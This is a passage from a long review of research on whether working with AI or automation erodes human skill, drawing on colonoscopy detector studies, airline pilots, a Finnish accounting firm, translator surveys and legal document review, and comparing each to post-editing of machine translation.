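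The change in patients is a more serious problem. People from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways that age and sex do not capture, above all in why they needed the examination. The centres had no recorded reason for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones, so no statistical adjustment could fully correct for this difference. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks such differences probably remain. Zhou also points out that the article does not make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds the season as a possible explanation, since the study compared autumn with winter.

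The examinations with the detector switched on give some support to these doubts. In the later period, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of the 734 examinations done with it. That is lower than the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be chance. In a randomised trial elsewhere, the same detector raised detection by about a fifth, which would have lifted 28.4% to about 34%. The rate was low on days with and without the detector, as it would be if the winter's patients had fewer adenomas.

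Budzyń and colleagues instead interpret the same figures as showing that exposure to AI made the doctors worse without it, and that switching it on made up for only part of the loss. They add that this loss could have led earlier randomised trials to exaggerate AI's benefit, if the doctors in the comparison groups already used it on other days. In the later period, for example, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but using AI may have lowered the 22.4%. Zhou finds the claim about earlier trials hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

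Critics also noticed that the study has no withdrawal times, which Zhou treats as an important gap. Withdrawal time is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, and a doctor who hurries will miss more. If the doctors kept their old pace or slowed down and still found less, haste could not be the cause. If they sped up, the reason might be a crowded schedule, or they might have learned to hurry from working with AI, in which case the shorter times would be part of the harm from AI.

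The study's other measures are compatible with the main result. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This change was not statistically significant, but the 20% fall is almost exactly the same as the fall in the detection rate, so the measure is just noisier. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, so they may have overlooked mostly minor growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the doctors could have been missing nearly half as many again without the study detecting it.

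The journal printed several letters about the study in December 2025. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish "whether this effect is genuine". They did not discuss the patient mix or the withdrawal times again, which the original article had listed among its limitations.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the entire drop, loss of skill through disuse would be an unlikely explanation, because the doctors had hardly stopped practising without AI. They carried out 648 such examinations in the later period, excluding the first 100 at each centre, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The study counted an average of 39 examinations with AI per doctor, which is very few for someone who has done more than 2,000. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three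 months, and wondered whether they had changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is consistent with this. They suggest that people who rely on a machine's recommendations become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. Those words describe effort, which can change in weeks.

An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues (2022) suggests one way this might happen. Endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when a detector was running. In one of the December letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for the machine's marks instead of searching systematically. After an AI detector failed to improve results at Stanford, Ladabaum (2023) raised a similar worry that doctors might, without noticing, expose the bowel lining less thoroughly because they assume the detector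 guarantees a good examination.

Both explanations concern examinations with the detector on. They can explain the Polish result only if the doctors searched less widely on AI days and kept doing so on other days, when they could see that the detector was off. That would be less like automation complacency than like Vicente and Matute's experiment, in which people kept making an AI's errors after they no longer had its help.

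Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, offer a less alarming account, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on reaching hidden folds or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is dangerous only if a hospital fails to preserve the ability to work when the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else, so we can't tell from it whether they reallocated their skills or just became careless.

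### Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI

A better design would follow the same doctors through a period with AI and then take it away completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did this at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

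The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Polyps are growths of any kind, so this measure does not require a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, though the data are compatible with 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that range, so a lasting drop as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in this group, at least for the larger polyps.

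The restriction to larger polyps matters because many adenomas are smaller than 5 millimetres. The number of advanced adenomas did not fall in Poland either. Both studies could be right if AI makes doctors overlook small growths but does not affect their detection of larger ones. That would be less harmful than missing larger growths, although doctors still would not know what they had missed.

The experienced group is also a weak test of dependence, since the detector gave them no measurable benefit. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may have disliked it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. A doctor who ignores the detector has no reason to search less carefully, and so has nothing to recover from when it is removed.

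The less experienced doctors did respond to the detector, but they were still learning. On average, their examinations in the last phase came about 17 months after those in the first. Doctors at that stage might be expected to improve over that time, so a level score could hide a small loss. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% is weak evidence of learning. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the final average mostly reflects the other four, and the rise disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors. The group's gains from AI seem to have lasted only while the AI was on.

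Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains why they found no harm. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any deskilling may therefore fade once the AI is gone. This is plausible if the Polish drop came from habits, but the Norwegian researchers never observed a drop that then went away. To do so, they would have had to switch the detector off for some examinations during the middle phase. They also averaged over the whole last phase, so a bad first week or two would barely show.

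### Three years at a Japanese hospital

A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI detectors in half of its examination rooms, so the same doctors worked with and without AI throughout, much as in Poland. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study included 53 doctors.

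The researchers matched each patient examined with AI to a similar patient examined without it, which left 4,712 patients for analysis. They kept a running total of each group's results. The total rises when doctors find adenomas more often than expected and falls when they find them less often, so a gradual decline in detection shows up as a change in the slope.

In the examinations without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. If alternating between examinations with and without AI could lower unaided detection by a fifth within three months, the decline should have been obvious after three years of alternating.

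But every doctor in the study had access to AI, so the study cannot show how they would have developed without it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the results reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. The editorial also mistakenly attributes the Polish drop mainly to less experienced endoscopists, though the Polish study included none.

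Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, report that doctors in the Japanese data found more large adenomas and more high-grade adenomas when they worked without AI, and detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggest that the detector distracts doctors with trivial growths, so that they miss important ones. The equivalent for a post-editor would be software that highlights so many minor slips that the editor pays less attention to a reversed instruction.

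The difference looks smaller in the counts. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, in equally large groups of patients. The percentages that alarmed Henry and East, 4.6% and 3.0%, appear to be shares of all the growths found. Doctors with AI found many more small growths, so the serious ones made up a smaller share. The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, at 31 without AI and 16 with it. The reply attributes this gap to differences between the patients, because the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and would be difficult to overlook. That is probably right, but it weakens the study's other conclusions, which also depend on the two groups being alike.

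The evidence from colonoscopy therefore gives little support to the claim that experienced doctors lose their ability to find adenomas when they use AI. One study found a large drop, but during a winter when the patients also changed, and two longer studies found none. AI may still change doctors' habits temporarily. The evidence that the detectors help looks fairly solid in at least one large health system. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where AI raised detection for endoscopists at every skill level. Forty-two randomly selected hospitals had received the detectors and 97 others had not. Testing doctors from both sets of hospitals without AI would supply the comparison group that the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies all lacked.

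### How much an endoscopist resembles a post-editor

Endoscopists and post-editors both search for something that may not be there, and neither learns right away what they missed. But an endoscopist using an AI detector still steers the camera, looks at every stretch of bowel and decides what each growth is, whereas a post-editor receives a finished translation of every sentence before starting to think about it. The detector's marks resemble the highlights that Sarti and colleagues gave to translators.

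So an endoscopist with AI gets nearly as much practice as one without it. In the invented model of a fading skill, the value of assisted work as practice (*k*) would be close to 1, and the model would predict little or no loss over a few years. The reassuring results from Norway and Japan fit that prediction. They are much weaker evidence about translators who have stopped translating, for whom *k* may be far lower.

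The doctors in Poland and Japan also had regular days without the machine. A translator who only post-edits has no such days, so nothing in their work would interrupt any habit of searching less widely, and nobody could measure it.

### Pilots who fly by hand

Airline pilots have given up far more practice than endoscopists, so they are a better test of Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. For decades, their job on a typical flight has been to program the automatic systems and then supervise them.

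The simplest way to test pilots' manual skill is to switch the automation off and see how accurately they fly. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*, compared airline pilots' manual flying with how much they had flown lately. They measured how closely each pilot kept to the intended path. They also analysed how the pilots moved the controls, because two pilots can follow the same path, one with small, early corrections and the other with large, late ones. Measurements of the path alone might miss such differences. Pilots' control movements were related to how much they had flown very recently.

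In *Flying the needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested a larger group on a harder task. They chose 126 airline pilots at random and had them fly an approach to a runway by hand, using what pilots call raw data. Radio beams mark the correct path to the runway, and two needles in the cockpit show whether the aircraft is left or right of the path and above or below it. Normally a computer follows the beams or tells the pilot how to steer, but with raw data the pilot has to work out each correction from the needles.

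The pilots were in four groups: captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots spend many hours in the air but make only a few flights a month, so they get few chances to land by hand. They strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and fleet type predicted accuracy better than anything else the researchers examined. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or time since flight school.

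This is stronger evidence that skill fades through disuse than any from colonoscopy. Pilots with thousands of hours were less accurate if they had not practised lately, so experience alone did not preserve the skill. However, the study compared different pilots at one time rather than following the same pilots between fleets. Airlines do not assign pilots to fleets at random, and long-haul pilots may differ in age or in the aircraft they are used to. Short-haul pilots also use a lot of automation, so the comparison is mainly about how often people practise and only indirectly about automation.

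In its reply to critics, the Polish team cites *Flying the needles* as an example of a similar effect in another field. The resemblance is limited because long-haul pilots go for long periods with hardly any manual landings, while the Polish endoscopists still worked without AI about half the time.

### Hand control and the thinking behind it

A pilot flying without automation has to steer the aircraft, but also know where it is, decide what to do next and notice when an instrument is wrong. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both steering and these mental skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots had, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

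The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of flying. Some lost track of the aircraft's position without a map display, while others struggled to decide which navigational step came next or did not recognise that an instrument had failed.

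Haslbeck and Hoermann found that hand control does fade, which seems to conflict with Casner's finding. Both results can hold if the loss is modest, because precise measurements of 126 pilots can reveal differences between groups that would not lower the grades of sixteen pilots who were all flying acceptably. Casner's finding agrees with the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, in which mental skills faded more than physical ones.

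Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues infer that people may keep these skills if they stay mentally involved while they supervise, for instance by working out where the aircraft should be before looking at the map. If so, what pilots do while the automation is flying matters more than how many hours they spend with it. The inference is uncertain because pilots who find navigation difficult may also be more likely to let their minds wander when a machine handles it. Casner and colleagues also had no scores from before the pilots moved to automated aircraft, so they could not show directly that anyone's skills had declined.

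For a translator, finding fluent words is perhaps the nearest thing to hand control, and working out what the source means is the nearest thing to navigation. A map display shows pilots where the aircraft is, so they no longer need to work out its position from several instruments. A machine draft likewise gives post-editors a finished translation, but to catch the missing "not" in the tablet leaflet, they must still work out what the Spanish says independently of the English on the screen.

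If post-editors lose skills the way the pilots did, a veteran would still write well and repair any error that someone pointed out, but would become less likely to suspect a sentence that looked fine. The experienced translators in van Tellingen's experiment did have more trouble finding errors than repairing them, but nobody knows whether they were once better at finding them.

The comparison with pilots is imperfect, because post-editors read source texts all day and so get more practice at comprehension than a pilot who watches a map gets at navigating without one. But pilots must pass regular simulator checks, and aviation authorities encourage them to practise flying by hand. Post-editors normally have neither, and could work for ten years without anyone asking them to translate a page from scratch.

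## What workers report, and an accounting office that lost a skill

A group of accountants in Finland worked for seven years much as a full-time post-editor does, because software prepared their figures and nobody asked them to work without it. Then their employer withdrew the software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the trouble that followed. The researchers later returned to the firm for a longer study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

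### What the software did

The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and does accounting for other companies. Its accountants track the machines, vehicles and buildings that each client owns and write off some of their cost each year. Accounts and tax returns follow different rules for this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client buys a machine for €100,000. In the first year, an accountant might write off €10,000 in the accounts and €25,000 in the tax return. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward, because in later years the write-offs will be smaller in the tax return than in the accounts. If nobody records these differences, after a few years it is hard to find out why the two sets of figures disagree. Official guidance gives little practical help, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

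In 2008 the firm bought a program for this task. The accountants entered the price of each item and a method for writing it off. The program calculated everything else and produced a report that looked just like the official tax form and included answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The program's maker updated it whenever the law changed.

The program worked well, but in 2015 managers withdrew it because they wanted all the firm's accounting in one system. (The 2018 paper mentions more than a decade of use, but the later study dates the program to 2008–2015.) The new system had no functions for this kind of work, so the accountants had to do it in Excel.

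They had asked for certain features beforehand but could not give a full list because they did not know everything the old program did. The firm left out a function that people had called a "luxury feature", which recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns. Nobody recorded them by hand either, and some months later clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. One accountant told the researchers, "We kind of didn't even know" that the program had been doing this. The firm had to hire consultants from the program's maker to trace the differences and correct the tax reports.

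The accountants had trouble calculating the more complicated write-offs and reporting them on the tax forms. They could look up a forgotten formula, but they also didn't know they were missing a step, which was worse because they had no reason to look for it.

Some of the accountants in the 2018 paper had never had the skill, including one who had not done this work before the program arrived. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues define skill erosion broadly enough to include skills that people never develop, and the case includes both this and real loss. The clearest example of loss is a woman the researchers call Sue, who had extensive experience with fixed assets and had joined the firm years before it bought the program. Afterwards she felt unsure how to do the task.

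### Why nobody noticed

The program almost never made a mistake. Before 2008 the tax office had often sent back questions about errors and unclear entries, but those questions nearly stopped. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports, but they began to submit them without checking. When the tax office did ask something, one accountant pasted in the program's answer. The program could display the reasoning behind its figures, but the accountants rarely used that feature.

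The firm had tried to protect its expertise. One accountant attended outside courses and taught the others what she learned. The firm encouraged the others to take outside courses too, but did not require it, and never tested them. Another accountant, Amy, often stopped listening during the internal sessions because the program already took account of the new rules. The accountant who had attended the courses disliked the decision to withdraw the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining knowledge with her.

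Managers saw a department doing more work with the same staff. After the change, the head of the unit, who knew the subject well, was surprised to find that accountants could not explain figures in their own tax reports. They told her the numbers came from the program.

The staff did not make clear progress until about mid-2017. They studied tax law, attended compulsory courses, solved practice cases together and worked out the old program's logic from its spreadsheets. Their slow recovery suggests that they lacked knowledge and were not just complacent, because complacent staff should have recovered as soon as they started paying attention. However, some of that time went into learning rules and procedures that were new to everyone.

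### How reliance and lost skill feed each other

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a diagram of feedback loops. People can make a burdensome task easier by doing it attentively until practice makes them fast, or by handing it to a machine. The machine helps immediately, while practice takes years. But relying on the machine then undermines the slower solution:

1. The program keeps working, so the accountants stop worrying about it.
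2. They pay less attention to the steps of the task, stop keeping up with the law and stop checking the reports.
3. Their skill fades, or never develops.
4. Doing the task without the program becomes harder than before, so they depend on the program more.

Another loop in the diagram involves managers. The program improved the department's results, so managers saw no reason to insist on training, and the accountants' skills declined further. The mathematical model by Aouad and colleagues covers the workers' side of this but leaves out managers. If the diagram is right, firms are most likely to neglect their employees' skills when results are good. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that strict professional standards, such as those in hospitals, could counteract this.

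The researchers drew the diagram from interviews that began in November 2016, more than a year after the firm's decision. Nobody tested the accountants' skills, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the problem themselves. They also wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. The mismatched balance sheets are stronger evidence than their impressions, because outsiders noticed them. The fourth step is the least certain. The accountants seem to have relied on the program almost completely once they were used to it, so losing skill could hardly have made them rely on it more.

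The case also differs from post-editing. The accountants typed in a few figures and received a finished form, so their assisted work would have almost no value as practice (*k* in the invented model), probably much less than a careful post-editor's. But their program was so reliable that they could do without their skill for seven years, which post-editors cannot do.

### What translators say they are losing

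A survey of the accountants in 2014 would probably have found nothing wrong. Amy later said she had "no worries whatsoever" while the program was running. This is a reason for caution with surveys of translators, because most translators still have their software.

Mao and Zheng (2025), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, studied translators' professional identity, or how they see themselves in their occupation. They interviewed 41 translators, nearly all of them Chinese, and analysed survey responses from 268 who used generative AI. About a quarter of interviewees felt AI had eroded their professional identity. They described using their skills less and feeling less capable and less proud of their work. Some experienced translators feared that relying too much on AI would hold back their professional growth. Most interviewees (63%) reported little disruption.

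The survey asked whether AI reduced people's use of their skills and limited their opportunities to develop, not whether they had become worse at translating. A translator can be frustrated about not using a skill because they still have it. But the argument that skills decay starts with disuse, so these answers are relevant as reports of lost practice.

Complaints about working conditions were more common. Just over half of the interviewees described falling rates, tighter deadlines and less work. Several of the newer translators gave themselves names such as "brick carriers" and "word babysitters". These names suggest dull work with little status, and they could describe the job accurately even if nobody's ability had changed.

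Survey respondents also rated their own knowledge of AI, including their ability to find and correct its errors. Those who rated themselves highly tended to be less dissatisfied with how AI had affected their work (a correlation of −0.25). Mao and Zheng conclude that knowledge of AI protects translators. Confidence could also explain this, since nobody checked whether the people who said they could find errors did find them.

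Dissatisfaction was highest among people who used AI moderately often and lower among the heaviest users. Mao and Zheng interpret this to mean that translators come to appreciate AI once they use it a lot. But they surveyed each person only once, so the heaviest users may be less dissatisfied because the most dissatisfied people cut back on AI or stopped using it. The analysis left out 84 people who did not use AI. The statistical model accounted for only 8.5% of the variation in dissatisfaction.

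Jiménez-Crespo and Rodríguez (2025), in *Is it AI or PE that worry translation professionals*, analysed written answers from a survey of 50 translators in the United States. When asked which parts of the process they might lose control over as AI spread, respondents most often mentioned creativity, followed by transfer, the researchers' term for producing the first version of a translation oneself. One respondent expected to lose "the act of translating" and thought people would become proofreaders.

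This is close to Bainbridge's worry about lost practice, but the respondents described losing a task, not forgetting how to do it. Another question asked about the main challenges translators might face in the age of AI. The most frequent themes were explaining the technology to clients and the public, translation quality, replacement by machines, and rates and competition. The researchers list 19 themes from all the answers, and loss of the translator's own skill is not one of them. This suggests that other problems came to mind first, but it doesn't show that the respondents thought their skills were safe, since no question asked about skill loss directly.

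People often treat these problems as one. In a single answer, one respondent expected to lose the power to negotiate rates, the chance to translate from scratch and the quality of the final result. The problems are connected in practice but have different remedies. Higher pay might give a post-editor time to catch more errors this week, but it would not restore practice in translating unless some of the work came without a draft.

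Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 translators in January and February 2026 for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*. Several argued that beginners should not use language models, or even ordinary machine translation, while they are still learning. A legal translator said of such tools, "I wouldn't recommend it for a beginner", because the user has to know what they are doing. This is a worry about failing to acquire a skill. The same translator also warned against complacency, comparing drafting with AI to boiling something on the stove, which you can't turn your back on.

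Chechelnitsky and colleagues use "deskilling" mostly to mean the way employers reorganise the work. Agencies break a translation into fragments, have a machine draft them and pay people to fix the drafts. This job requires less of a translator's expertise from the first day, whether or not that expertise later fades. One in-house translator described pressure from an employer who saw AI as the future and expected much faster work.

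Few of these translators were likely to have lost much practice, because they rarely used language models to translate and mostly used them to look up words, check context or compare possible versions. The researchers also found many participants through academic and personal contacts. People who have post-edited full time for years would have the most informative experience, but they are hard to identify in any of these samples.

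### Office workers, engineers and clinicians

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work, and collected examples of tasks they had used it for. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. Respondents also described spending less time gathering information and solving problems, and more time verifying information and fitting the AI's answers to the task.

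The link with confidence could arise because trust makes people check less, or because people trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. The survey is better evidence that people are complacent, or sensibly saving effort, than that they have lost skill.

In a study published in December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. The study describes a "paradox of supervision": engineers need coding skills to supervise an AI that writes code, but using the AI heavily may erode those skills. Some said they sometimes solved a problem without AI to stay in practice. Their concern is notable because they know the tools unusually well. But they were describing a risk, and the study did not test whether their coding had deteriorated.

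In a 2026 US survey, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were also concerned about losing skills because of AI. Concern is far more widespread than the measured evidence from colonoscopy would suggest, since two longer studies found no lasting decline in experienced doctors. The clinicians may be right about tasks that nobody has studied, such as writing notes or working out a diagnosis. They may also have heard about the Polish study, which attracted a lot of attention. These percentages measure concern, so a hospital could not use them to estimate how many of its doctors have lost skills.

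### What people can judge about themselves

People can report fairly reliably that they have stopped doing something. The accountants knew that they no longer checked the reports, and the knowledge workers could describe spending more time on verification. These changes in habit matter because they often come before a loss of skill, and a performance test would not reveal them. Interviews can also show why people changed. We know only from interviews that Amy ignored her training because she thought it concerned the program and not her.

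Judging whether a skill has declined is much harder. The person has to remember how well they once did the task and compare that with how well they would do it now, without having tried. For seven years the accountants had no occasion to try, and a full-time post-editor may never have one.

The students and translators who misjudged how software had affected them were at least thinking about work they had just done, as were the programmers who learned Trio with AI, some of whom could see the gaps in their understanding. People who lose a skill over years have no single recent task from which to judge the loss.

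Surveys would therefore be more informative if they asked workers about events instead of ability. The accountants would probably have said no if someone had asked them in 2014 whether they were losing their skills. But if the question had been when they last completed a tax form without the program, Sue would have said about six years ago, and Amy might have said never.

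## Lawyers who review machine output

Nobody kept count of the mistakes that the Finnish accountants missed. In law, researchers have counted misses since at least 1985, in a task called document review. Each side in a large lawsuit may have to search its own files, sometimes hundreds of thousands of emails and reports, and hand over those that bear on the dispute. Two numbers describe how well the search went:

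recall = relevant files found ÷ all relevant files

precision = relevant files found ÷ all files selected

Recall is the catch rate applied to documents, or the share of all relevant files that the search finds. The total number of relevant files is just as hard to know as the catch rate's denominator, because it includes missed files that are still somewhere in the archive. Precision, the share of selected files that are relevant, is easy to judge because the lawyer can read the selected files.

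### Searchers who thought they had found 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The company had put almost 40,000 documents into an IBM system that could search them for any word. The two lead lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

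Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not found and had the lawyers judge them, without saying where the documents came from. Average recall was 20%. The true figure may have been lower, since the samples covered only the parts of the archive that seemed most likely to contain relevant documents.

The searchers had failed to guess how other people would phrase things. They searched for "accident", but people who might have been to blame had written about a "difficulty" or an "unfortunate situation". One technical subject appeared in the files under five different names. The lawyers did recognise relevant documents when they saw them, and when they judged the same documents twice, their answers were almost identical.

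The lawyers overestimated their recall because they saw only what the system retrieved. On average, 79% of that was relevant, so the results looked good. A post-editor who reads a fluent draft without checking the source has the same problem, since nothing in the draft shows what is missing.

Lawyers could avoid bad keywords by reading every file, but people who do so also miss many relevant files. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared full manual review with a process in which people read a small part of the collection and use software to help find the other relevant documents. Their data came from a 2009 research exercise that used 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Two teams using software handled five mock requests and read an average of 1.9% of the collection. For comparison,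 law students or professional reviewers judged samples of documents by hand, and a senior lawyer settled disputed decisions.

| | With software | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in recall could be due to chance, unlike the difference in precision. Recall in manual review also varied between requests, from about 25% to about 80%.

Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They classed 65% of these as plain errors and only 4% as debatable. One request covered anything about destroying documents, and a reviewer had rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m.

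The study's design favours the software. Cormack helped run one of the two teams, and the researchers chose those two out of eleven because they seemed most likely to beat manual review. The teams could also appeal against the manual reviewers' decisions, and their appeals shaped the final answers. So the study is good evidence that assisted review can beat reading everything, but not that it usually does.

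Even with no machine to make them complacent, the manual reviewers missed roughly two relevant documents in five. So if a lawyer who checks AI output today catches only 60% of its errors, that figure alone does not show that the lawyer's skill has declined.

### When a human check lowers recall

Lawyers now also use generative AI for document review. The law firm Redgrave tested one such tool on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation and reported a recall of 88%. An older process, in which software ranked the files and junior contract lawyers made the decisions, reached 64%.

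Cormack and Grossman (2026) object in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that only the older process included the junior lawyers' decisions. When they gave the same lawyers the final say over the AI tool's selections, recall fell from 88% to 59.5%. The lawyers had rejected about a third of the relevant documents the tool had found.

"Relevant" here means accepted by one expert, who judged a sample of 1,000 documents and accepted 73. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents this expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they accepted. Some of this is reasonable disagreement. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier study in which one expert judged the same documents twice. Of the documents he accepted at least once, he accepted only 60% to 81% both times, depending on the category.

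Reviewers in such a process partly apply a different standard, so an organisation cannot assume that they will catch the machine's errors and leave its correct decisions alone. The students who post-edited ChatGPT's German-to-Spanish translation also replaced correct wordings with wrong ones.

### What junior lawyers learned from the work

Lawyers have a particular reason to worry about deskilling. Junior lawyers traditionally read documents and wrote first drafts, which senior lawyers corrected. After some years the juniors knew enough to correct other people's drafts. If machines do the reading and drafting, junior lawyers may start out reviewing work they have never done. Tsim and colleagues call this failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". It would take years to show, because today's senior lawyers learned the old way.

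One reply is that the old work taught very little, which is fairly convincing for document review. In the second phase of its work for the 2009 exercise, one team reviewed about 20 documents a minute, or one every three seconds, which leaves little time to learn any law. Reviewers also seldom find out whether they were right. In both comparisons above, contract lawyers or the staff of specialist companies did much of the manual review, rather than trainees whom a law firm was preparing for senior work. Even before generative AI arrived, many firms may therefore have lost any training value that document review had.

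Writing first drafts is harder to dismiss as training. To write a memo on an unfamiliar question, a junior lawyer has to work out what several court decisions establish together, and then sees what a senior lawyer changes. This combines practice with feedback, which post-editors rarely get.

AI could help teach junior lawyers because it can give them good explanations at any hour, but a clear explanation of a rule does not give them practice in finding the rule in a pile of cases. According to Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, 16 American professors of contract law compared short answers to students' questions without knowing who had written them. They preferred a language model's answer to another professor's about three-quarters of the time.

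Whether juniors get that practice also depends on money. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, co-host Jen Leonard describes a worry that juniors will run short of work if firms can't bill clients for their learning time. Her guest Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks many firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development. These are opinions, but Schwarcz has run several of the experiments on how AI affects legal work.

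### Trials of AI on legal tasks

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first of these trials, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They had 127 students at two law schools complete six realistic assignments, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that bases its answers on documents it retrieves. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Both tools substantially improved quality on four of the six assignments and saved time on nearly all of them, according to LawNext's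 *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Vincent AI mainly made students faster and had a smaller effect on quality.

The students' work also contained some invented material. In *Ready for Primetime* (2025), vLex, which sells Vincent AI, reports that the tool invented less than either o1-preview or the students did. The company has an interest in this result, but the comparison is a reminder that lawyers also get references wrong without AI.

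In both trials the students mostly used AI to produce work, but *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested people whose job was to check. When someone sued by a debt collector doesn't respond, a court can rule for the collector by default, but only if the collector's papers meet certain legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend about four minutes per case checking these papers.

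The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the students had an AI assistant that judged each requirement and quoted the passage it relied on. These students were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement.

If each unmet requirement is counted separately, the unaided students caught 67 of 89 defects (75%) and the aided students caught 75 (84%). Six of the eight extra catches involved the requirement that the collector not ask for more in the final request than in the original complaint. Aided students also raised fewer false alarms. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students had avoided, which suggests some automation bias.

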